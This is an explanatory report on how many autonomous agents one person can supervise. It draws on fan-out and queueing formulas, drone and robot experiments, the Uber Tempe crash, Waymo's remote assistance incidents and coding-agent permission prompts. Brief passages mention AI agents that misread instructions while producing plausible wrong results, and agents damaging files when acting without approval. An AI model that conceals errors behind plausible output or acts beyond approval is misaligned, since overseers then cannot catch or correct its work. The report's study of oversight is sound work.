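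An autopilot's surprises are easier to prevent because its rules do not change. Once a pilot learns what VNAV ALT does, that knowledge applies on every later flight, and a method like Rushby's can search for the remaining potential surprises. An AI agent based on a language model has no comparable list of modes and may handle the same request differently on two occasions, so its supervisor can learn its habits but not a complete set of rules. Supervisors of such agents might benefit more from practising on varied failures than from studying a manual, though the Delft result suggests that practice would mainly help with problems related to those practised.

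A pilot in a stall has seconds to act, whereas someone whose coding agent has edited the wrong file can usually stop it, read what happened and undo the change. Surprise slows the response in both cases, but the delay would do little harm in the second. It would matter more if the agent were about to send a payment or delete the only copy of something.

But the pilots could also see that they had misunderstood the aircraft, because it stayed level. An AI agent that misreads an instruction may produce a plausible result in the expected format, and the supervisor is never surprised because nothing afterwards reveals the error. When an agent visibly goes off course, its supervisor has to work out what it is doing before helping it, and any other agents that need attention have to wait.

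## Four drones and one operator: calculating how many agents a person can supervise

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers worked out a way to estimate how many agents one person can supervise, a number they called fan-out.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define two measures of how much attention a robot needs. An unattended robot may work well for a while, but its performance eventually drops when it meets an obstacle or finishes its task. Neglect time is how long the robot can run before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to restore it to that level.

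Suppose an agent can run for 20 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of attention. A full cycle lasts 22 minutes, and the agent takes up 2 of them, or one eleventh of the supervisor's time. Eleven such agents would keep the supervisor busy all the time. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The 1 stands for the agent the supervisor is helping while the other ten run by themselves. Someone steering a car by hand can neglect it only for a moment, so the car's fan-out is barely above 1.

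A longer neglect time does not always mean a better agent. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers could lengthen it by making a robot drive more slowly, because it would take longer to reach the next obstacle. Designers could also build a robot that runs for hours but needs instructions in formal logic, which might take more time to write than the robot saves.

### What goes into the two times

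Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, catching up on its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. They suspect that catching up limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Surprise makes this step longer, as it did for the airline pilots.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots, and the researchers counted how many robots were moving at any moment. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that planned a way round them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1. In another test, the figure for the simplest robots at their highest speed was 0.9, which means people could not keep even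 one robot moving all the time.

The researchers couldn't measure interaction time directly, because most of it is spent thinking, so they calculated it from fan-out and the time each robot stayed active. All three kinds of robot had the same controls, so interaction time should have been about the same for each. It was in the main tests, but it differed when a smaller display forced people to scroll. These results suggest that the formula is a fair approximation but leaves something out.

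Neglect time depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting robots run on their own and timing them until they got stuck. These times were much too long because, in practice, people stepped in earlier, redirecting robots that were heading for a dead end and giving shorter goals to robots they did not trust. An agent that is often odd but right could therefore have a short neglect time even if it never needs help, because its supervisor keeps checking on it.

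### Agents that have to wait

The basic formula assumes that every agent gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is unrealistic because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. When two agents need help at once, one has to wait. An agent also waits if its supervisor hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish this delay from time in the queue, when the supervisor knows about the agent's trouble but is busy with something else.

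Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 3 minutes before it gets its 2 minutes of help, fan-out falls from 11 to 5. Suppose the agents are also less predictable. Neglect time drops to 10 minutes because they go off course or their supervisor checks on them sooner. Each interaction takes 3 minutes because the supervisor first has to work out what happened. Waiting rises to 5 minutes because the supervisor is busy more often and for longer.

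| | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 20 min | 2 min | 3 min | 11 | 5 |
| Less predictable agent | 10 min | 3 min | 5 min | about 4 | about 2 |

None of the three times got worse by more than a factor of two, but together the changes cut the number of agents one person can supervise by more than half.

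Putting the waiting time in the denominator is debatable, because an agent in the queue uses none of its supervisor's attention. Waiting lengthens each agent's cycle, so a supervisor could fit in more agents, though each would spend more of its time in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait as extra interaction time because the agent performs badly throughout. They describe the result as a conservative upper limit and say they do not intend it as an accurate prediction.

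Nobody can work out this limit before trying the job, either, because the waiting time depends on how many agents there are.

### The four-drone experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation where each person supervised four drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The supervisor had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, make sure each drone attacked the right target at the right time, and answer occasional questions from a commander.

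There were 12 participants, nine of whom had some experience as pilots, though none had operated real drones. After at least an hour and a half of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions. One session contained 7 events that required a new plan and the other contained 13. Each person used one of four versions of the software:

| Version | Help from the computer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's schedule as text |
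| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline |
| Active | Also marked periods when several drones would need attention, and suggested changes |
| Superactive | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed this within 30 seconds |

On average, interactions took 81.5 seconds, drones waited in the queue for 35.0 seconds, and trouble went unnoticed for 263.7 seconds, more than two thirds of the combined time. Typically, a supervisor forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it.

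When the researchers included the waits from the busier session in the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. It fell by 36% even in the superactive version, where the computer did most of the routine work.

The active version was meant to prevent overload, but when people had no specific task, they fixated on removing the busy periods the computer had predicted. Sometimes a suggested change solved one conflict but created another. Meanwhile, they lost track of the drones, and in the busier session they took significantly longer to notice trouble than with the superactive version.

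Each version had only three people, so one unusually forgetful person could have changed its average a great deal. The differences in unnoticed time across the four versions could have been due to chance, so the range from 36% to 67% is weak evidence about which kind of automation is best. The finding that unnoticed trouble caused most of the waiting is stronger because it rests on all 12 people.

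The researchers may have overestimated how long trouble went unnoticed, because they counted all the time when a drone needed help and the supervisor was doing nothing. This would have included any time the supervisor spent thinking about a problem they had already seen, before clicking on the drone. But even if half of the total was spent thinking, the other half would still be nearly four times as long as the wait in the queue.

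The supervisors were inactive during these waits, so they had time to help but didn't know they needed to. This is an argument for having AI agents stop and ask for help when they detect trouble, which replaces a long unnoticed wait with a shorter one in the queue.

### Checking the formulas against a real limit

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether either formula correctly predicts how many robots one person can supervise. Twelve people, mostly students, sent teams of 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. For each object, the supervisor had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something on video. Any robot still in the maze after eight minutes was lost.

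Larger teams collected more objects, but only up to six robots. People with six or eight robots also lost more of them than people with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

The basic formula gave inconsistent answers. Its estimate rose with the number of robots people had when the researchers took the measurements, and only the measurements from teams of six and eight gave an answer between four and six. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time changed a great deal. People with few robots had time to micromanage them, and changed their goals and routes when they seemed to behave erratically. People with many robots mostly let them run. (Larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer.)

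The formula with waiting time gave similar answers for every team size, but they were too low. That would make sense if it counts time in the queue as though it used up the supervisor's attention. *Live Document*, a survey of human-robot interaction, calls fan-out "only a designer guideline", which seems about right. Fan-out can help a designer see that halving the interaction time would help more than slightly lengthening the neglect time, but it shouldn't be the basis for deciding how many people work a night shift.

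A supervisor with two unpredictable agents may look into every odd action, while one with eight may let most of them pass. The second supervisor has a higher measured neglect time, and therefore a higher fan-out, partly because they check less. Crandall and Cummings also estimated how often people chose the right robot to help next, and found that the rate fell as teams grew.

### Why variability matters when the averages stay the same

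Both formulas use average times. But suppose one kind of agent always needs a minute of help, while another usually needs half a minute and occasionally needs ten minutes. Even if both average one minute, the second kind will cause much longer queues.

For a simple queue, the average wait is:

mean wait = *S* × *u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2

Here *S* is the average interaction time and *u* is utilisation, the share of time the supervisor is busy. The term *c*² measures how much interaction times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 if every interaction takes equally long.

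The formula follows from what an agent finds when it asks for help:

1. The supervisor is busy with probability *u*. If so, the current interaction has an average of *S* × (1 + *c*²) / 2 left to run.
2. Other agents may already be waiting. Requests arrive at a rate of *u* / *S*, so if the average wait is *W*, an average of *uW* / *S* agents are in the queue. Helping them takes *uW*.
3. The average wait is therefore *W* = *uS*(1 + *c*²) / 2 + *uW*. Solving this for *W* gives the formula.

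Variation in the length of interactions affects how much time is left in the current one when another agent needs the supervisor. If every interaction lasts a minute, an agent that finds the supervisor busy will arrive with half a minute left on average. If some interactions are very long, the agent is more likely to arrive during one of those, because they take up more of the day.

With an average interaction time of one minute, the formula gives these waits in minutes:

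| Supervisor's utilisation | All interactions equal (*c*² = 0) | Moderate variation (*c*² = 1) | High variation (*c*² = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9.0 | 22.5 |

The last column would apply if 19 interactions in 20 took about 32 seconds and the other took nearly ten minutes. Agents would then wait five times as long as in the first column, although the supervisor would do the same amount of work. An agent whose surprises are usually trivial but sometimes need a long investigation therefore delays help for all the others. The supervisor can reduce the delay by stopping that agent and dealing with the quick requests first, but must then get back into the difficult problem later.

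The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and at a constant average rate. It also assumes that the supervisor notices each request at once, takes them in order, finishes one before starting the next, and works at the same speed however long the queue is. A constant rate is unrealistic when a supervisor has only a few agents, because an agent that is already waiting does not send another request, so the formula overstates the wait.

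A version for small groups corrects this last problem. Take the steady agents from the earlier example, which run for 20 minutes and need 2 minutes of help, but let both times vary at random around these averages, with *c*² = 1:

| Agents | Supervisor's utilisation | Average wait in the queue | Agents running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 min | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 min | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 min | 8.4 |
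| 15 | 96% | 9.1 min | 9.6 |

The basic formula gave a limit of 11 agents. With ordinary random variation, each of those 11 would wait more than four minutes for two minutes of help. Adding agents still increases the average number running, but by less each time and never above ten. These figures also leave out unnoticed problems, which caused most of the waiting in the four-drone experiment.

### The 70% limit

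Cummings and Mitchell say several studies found that people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. One study they cite, by Cummings and Guerlain, had people supervise Tomahawk missiles in a simulation. The 70% limit comes partly from one research group's military simulations, and it is uncertain how well it applies to someone who reviews software or answers questions from a dozen AI agents.

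Queueing theory supports a limit well below 100%, but there is no threshold at 70%. If interaction times have a *c*² of 1, the average wait is 1.5 times the interaction time at 60% utilisation, 2.3 times at 70%, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. The right limit depends on how much harm a delay would do. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question can usually wait ten minutes, but a drone heading for a missile battery can't. For the steady agents in the table above, a limit of 70% would allow eight agents per operator.

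Utilisation is also hard to measure well. Cummings and Mitchell call it a gross measure because it doesn't distinguish between different kinds of interaction. Computer logs capture clicks and commands more easily than watching or thinking, so someone who appears busy 40% of the time may be reading for most of the rest. Low utilisation doesn't guarantee good supervision either, since people who are seldom busy may get bored and stop looking.

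Spare capacity can still be useful. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people who worked alone with 16 pairs who shared the same robots. Some had six robots that searched buildings for bombs, and others also had eight that cleared mines. Each person in a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots at a time than a person working alone. When the task included clearing mines, people in pairs also answered 42% more of a commander's questions and reported less mental effort.

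Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance. But the second person added little to the main task. Pairs found about 7 bombs compared with 5 for people alone, a difference that could be due to chance with so few teams. In the version with mines, pairs cleared about 30 compared with 28. The researchers think the task limited the results, because there were only five buildings and the remaining mines were hard to find. In this experiment, the pairs' spare attention required a second supervisor. A simulation by the same researchers suggests that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

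### Is there a plateau near eight?

Olsen and Wood measured fan-outs from 0.9 to 9.1, depending on the robot and the maze. They also explained the idea of a plateau, beyond which extra robots add little, and used a range of 4 to 12 robots to show how many tests it would take to find one. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) credits them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but their paper doesn't report this result.

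Better evidence for a limit near eight comes from *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), which used a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved when people went from four robots to eight but got worse at twelve, and workload rose with each increase. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern, but the two papers share several authors and describe the result in almost the same words, so they may not be independent evidence. Because only three team sizes were tested, the best number could be anywhere between about five and eleven.

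A queue alone would not cause the drop at twelve, because in the table for small groups the number of running agents levels off but never falls. The extra robots must have done some harm beyond waiting for help, perhaps by getting in each other's way or by taking up attention while they were running normally.

The fan-out formula treats an agent that is running well as needing no attention, which is wrong when the supervisor has to keep watching it. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes an experiment designed to measure the effect of watching without any direct interaction. In it, 24 people monitored three to nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting. Researchers at Coventry University judged five vehicles to be efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. Earlier estimates had ranged from 2 to 12, and the study attributes much of this spread to experiments that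 mixed watching with interactions of different lengths and complexity.

The amount of automation also explains some of the spread. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared results from earlier studies of drones, missiles and air traffic control. The maximum number of vehicles per person ranged from 1 to 12. It was usually four or five when the computer helped with navigation and needed approval for its decisions, and reached 8 to 12 only when the computer could act unless the supervisor objected, or handled navigation entirely by itself.

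This comparison doesn't show that replacing approvals with vetoes would let someone supervise twice as many agents equally well. The researchers had to judge each study's level of automation afterwards, and most studies had no common measure of performance. The figures of 8 and 12 vehicles came from one-way munitions and missiles, which leave a supervisor little time for anything except choosing their goals. Ruff and colleagues compared approvals and vetoes directly, with up to four drones, and found that people performed better when they approved the computer's decisions than when they could only veto them.

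Vetoes can also fail. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to overrule its decision to fire. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The short veto period was only part of the problem, because the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators had too little training. Still, a system that needs less of a supervisor's time per decision may just be getting less supervision.

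Some tasks have no plateau near eight. Becker and colleagues ran an online game in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots. For pushing an object through a maze, the best number seemed to be about 130. Every robot received the same command, so the players had only one thing to control. A supervisor is therefore limited by the number of separate situations they have to understand, and ten AI agents working through identical forms may be easier to supervise than three working on unrelated projects.

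### When several agents need help at once

The number of robots one person can supervise can look high when the robots rarely need help. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks such as placing a disk on a rod. The robots practised by themselves, and a person stepped in when one failed to put the objects back for the next attempt. On a test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of practice. The researchers estimated that ten such robots would keep one person busy for 10 × 42 / 1,365, or about 31% of the time. For the disk task, the estimate was 8.5%.

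Applied to the same numbers, the basic fan-out formula gives a limit of about 33 robots per person on the test-tube task and almost 120 on the disk task. Qiao and colleagues did not test even ten robots together, and they warn that averages do not limit how many alerts might arrive at once or how long a robot might wait.

If the test-tube robots failed independently, two or more of the ten would need help at once only about 3% of the time. But a change in the lighting or a faulty software update might stop all ten together, and the last would have to wait while the supervisor dealt with the other nine. AI agents that run on the same language model or depend on the same website could also fail together, so their supervisors would be busiest when each failure was hardest to explain.

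Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help while the others continue. They haven't tested this, but it should work well when a paused agent does no harm. It should work less well for self-driving cars, which can block traffic if they stop in the middle of a road to wait for help.

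## Robotaxis: one person watching one car, and 70 people assisting 3,000

Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a supervisor behind the wheel to watch the car constantly. This kind of supervision failed in a fatal crash in 2018. Cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat instead send questions to people in an office, who may help a different car each time. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses this second method and has published enough about its staffing for a rough calculation of its oversight ratio.

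### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber trained the supervisors in its cars to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video from inside the car to work out where the supervisor was looking. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, usually for less than three seconds. Her final look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted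 five. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and to leave real emergencies to the supervisor. The warning therefore sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations that Volvo ran afterwards.

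The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Occasional glances were enough in the four-hour drone experiment, but they are useless when the whole event takes less time than a look at a phone.

The NTSB called the supervisor's distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Complacency fits the timing better than a vigilance decrement, because her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes into the drive. Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she took control three seconds later. One such response is little evidence, but it illustrates the appeal of having the car alert its supervisor when she needs to take over.

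Uber could have checked how its supervisors behaved, because every test car had an inward-facing camera. But managers rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Even with so few reviews, Uber caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rules in less than a year. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the supervisor in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If she usually behaved as she did on the trip that ended in the crash, ten minutes of video would probably have revealed the problem.

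About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events, but could also have spotted the pedestrian or noticed the supervisor watching television. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again and drove no faster than 25 mph.

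### What a remote assistant sees, answers and cannot do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their driverless vehicles from a distance. The replies include Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, about driverless trucks, and a ten-page letter from Waymo. As Waymo's letter describes it, a request for help works like this:

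1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently go on. It keeps driving, or waits safely, in the meantime.
2. Software passes the question to a free remote assistant who is certified for that kind of request.
3. The assistant answers. The task may be as simple as checking whether anyone is in the car, or may involve drawing a path around an obstacle.
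4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to cross its path.
5. The assistant goes back into a pool and takes the next question, from whichever car asks.

Assistants answer a car's request in seconds, on average, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before the answer arrives. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, assistants get the car's view and sound along with its planned action, while those at Motional can see only outside the car.

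Waymo's assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and they do not watch a car until it sends a request, so they cannot help it avoid a collision. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it had already braked by itself. The NTSB reports that an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, they had used it only in training.

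Assistants don't have to keep watch through long, uneventful stretches, as the supervisor in Tempe had to, but they begin each request knowing nothing about the situation and have to understand it within seconds.

### What 43 cars per assistant means

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Each week, the cars provided more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, so each assistant-hour covered about 34 rides and 340 miles.

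Some of the 3,000 cars are always parked, charging or under repair. If moving cars average 15 to 20 mph, a fleet that drives four million miles a week has about 1,200 to 1,600 cars moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per assistant. But the 70 assistants include a team that handles collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 are free for ordinary questions.

These figures don't show how busy the assistants are. If a request takes 30 seconds and each car asks for help every four miles, an assistant covering 43 cars handles 85 requests an hour. That assistant is busy 71% of the time, close to the ceiling that drone researchers suggest, and is at risk of overload. If each car asks every 100 miles, an assistant covering the same number of cars gets three or four requests an hour, is busy 3% of the time and is at risk of boredom.

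The fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026, and Waymo planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). By November, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Ride counts understate the driving that can produce questions, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard found in state data (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

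Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of assistants. With 70 assistants, each would have had 57 cars in October 2026 and would have 286 at the end of 2027. Keeping the ratio at 43 cars per assistant would take about 470 assistants by then. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per car, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

### What seven companies disclosed

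*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the results of the senator's investigation. The table combines these results with details from the companies' letters.

| Company | Where assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7¾ hours, with 10 minutes' break for every 75 worked |
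| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms | Not disclosed |

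All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in, which is needed to calculate how busy the assistants are. Waymo also withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, although its published totals give the average. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, but it didn't disclose the total number of interactions. The drop suggests that the cars got better at passing obstacles, but total requests could have risen or fallen.

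The senator's report treats signal delay as a major concern. It cites research showing that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An assistant needs seconds to look and decide, so an extra tenth of a second probably matters little. Aurora's 12-hour shifts seem more serious, even though its assistants get breaks away from their desks.

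### A wrong answer to a car's question

Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, he doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

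The car would have done better without help. It can reject a path that would take it into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. But it requested help with the bus because it could not identify what it was detecting with confidence, so it had little to check the answer against. The companies' assurance is therefore weakest for the questions where a car most needs a person's help.

The senator's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or that a slow connection delayed the picture. Neither seems likely to explain the error. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly hide the lights of a stationary bus. The assistant may have glanced too quickly, or taken a cue from the other vehicles driving past. Waymo measures its assistants partly on how long they take, which gives them a reason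 to hurry. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Wrongly answering "no" put children at risk, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have delayed the car briefly. When one mistake is much more dangerous than the other, Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before the car moves.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early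 on, when it had far fewer cars.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It reports from a public hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote assistants it had for its fleet.

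By a rough calculation, 70 assistants are more than enough on a normal day but far too few in an emergency. If each Waymo car requests help once every 100 miles, the assistants receive about 240 requests an hour in total, and hardly any car has to wait. If 1,500 cars request help at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about 11 minutes. Real delays could easily be longer, because the assistants also serve other cities and a car that gets an answer may reach another traffic light without power a few streets later.

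A ratio based on averages, like the queueing formula, relies on requests arriving independently, but the power cut made them arrive together. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first. An assistant who helps one car at a time would have difficulty resolving this.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, whose four-drone experiment measured how long agents wait for help, called for regulation of remote assistance.

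Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less. This should help in the next power cut, but perhaps not in a flood. Zoox has a more general safeguard. It tracks how busy its assistants are and, if they get too busy, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer cars available. Zoox doesn't need to predict what will cause the extra work, but it would have to act before the cars were stuck.

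### Official rules

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In April 2026, California adopted rules that allow its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to Political Bytes (2026). After the power cut, San Francisco officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. California also requires training for remote assistants, according to Zoox's letter, and the DMV reviews those who work in the state, according to Nuro's.

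China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote supervisor for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo's average of 43 cars per assistant is about 14 times that limit. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off, but does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

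A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it treats a car that requests help every mile the same as one that requests it once a week. A limit on response times adapts to the load, and one that covered requests from the cars would have exposed the backlog in San Francisco. However, a company could meet either rule by making its cars request help less often, even if their driving had not improved.

### Errors the car doesn't recognise

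Suppose a fleet makes 100 dangerous misjudgements in a month. The cars send 60 of these cases to remote assistants, who answer 90% correctly and so prevent 54 errors. The other 46 get through. Even perfect assistants could prevent only six more, because 40 cases never reach them. Now suppose the company changes the software so that the cars send only 40 of the 100 cases. The assistants have less to do, and the company can give each of them more cars, but 64 errors get through.

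Some of Waymo's real errors may never have reached an assistant. In December 2025 it recalled its cars' software after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo had found a software problem that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. If the software had classified the way as clear, nothing would have triggered a request for an assistant's help.

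Roadworks caused similar trouble. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one sends no question to the assistants, so they could all be idle while it drives into the closure.

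Crash records are better evidence than a staffing ratio of whether the cars can safely go unwatched, because they include harm whether or not the car requested help. According to Waymo's own analysis, which Nusca cites, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. But crash records miss a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Detecting such errors requires a check that doesn't depend on the car reporting them, such as the cameras on the Austin school bus, which record vehicles that ignore its stop arms.

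## Permission prompts in a coding agent: 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

A coding agent can ask for approval before every action of a risky type, whereas a robotaxi asks for help only when its software flags uncertainty. In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing these routine approvals with an automatic check.

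### Why the requests pile up

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent can read the code without permission because reading changes nothing, but it has to ask four times for permission to run the test, edit the file, install a missing package and run the test again. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, often over a simple script or a routine network call.

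Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests. One said that approving them defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The requests are also hard to judge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most coding agents show the raw command on a single line, which gives the supervisor very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports fall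 into both groups).

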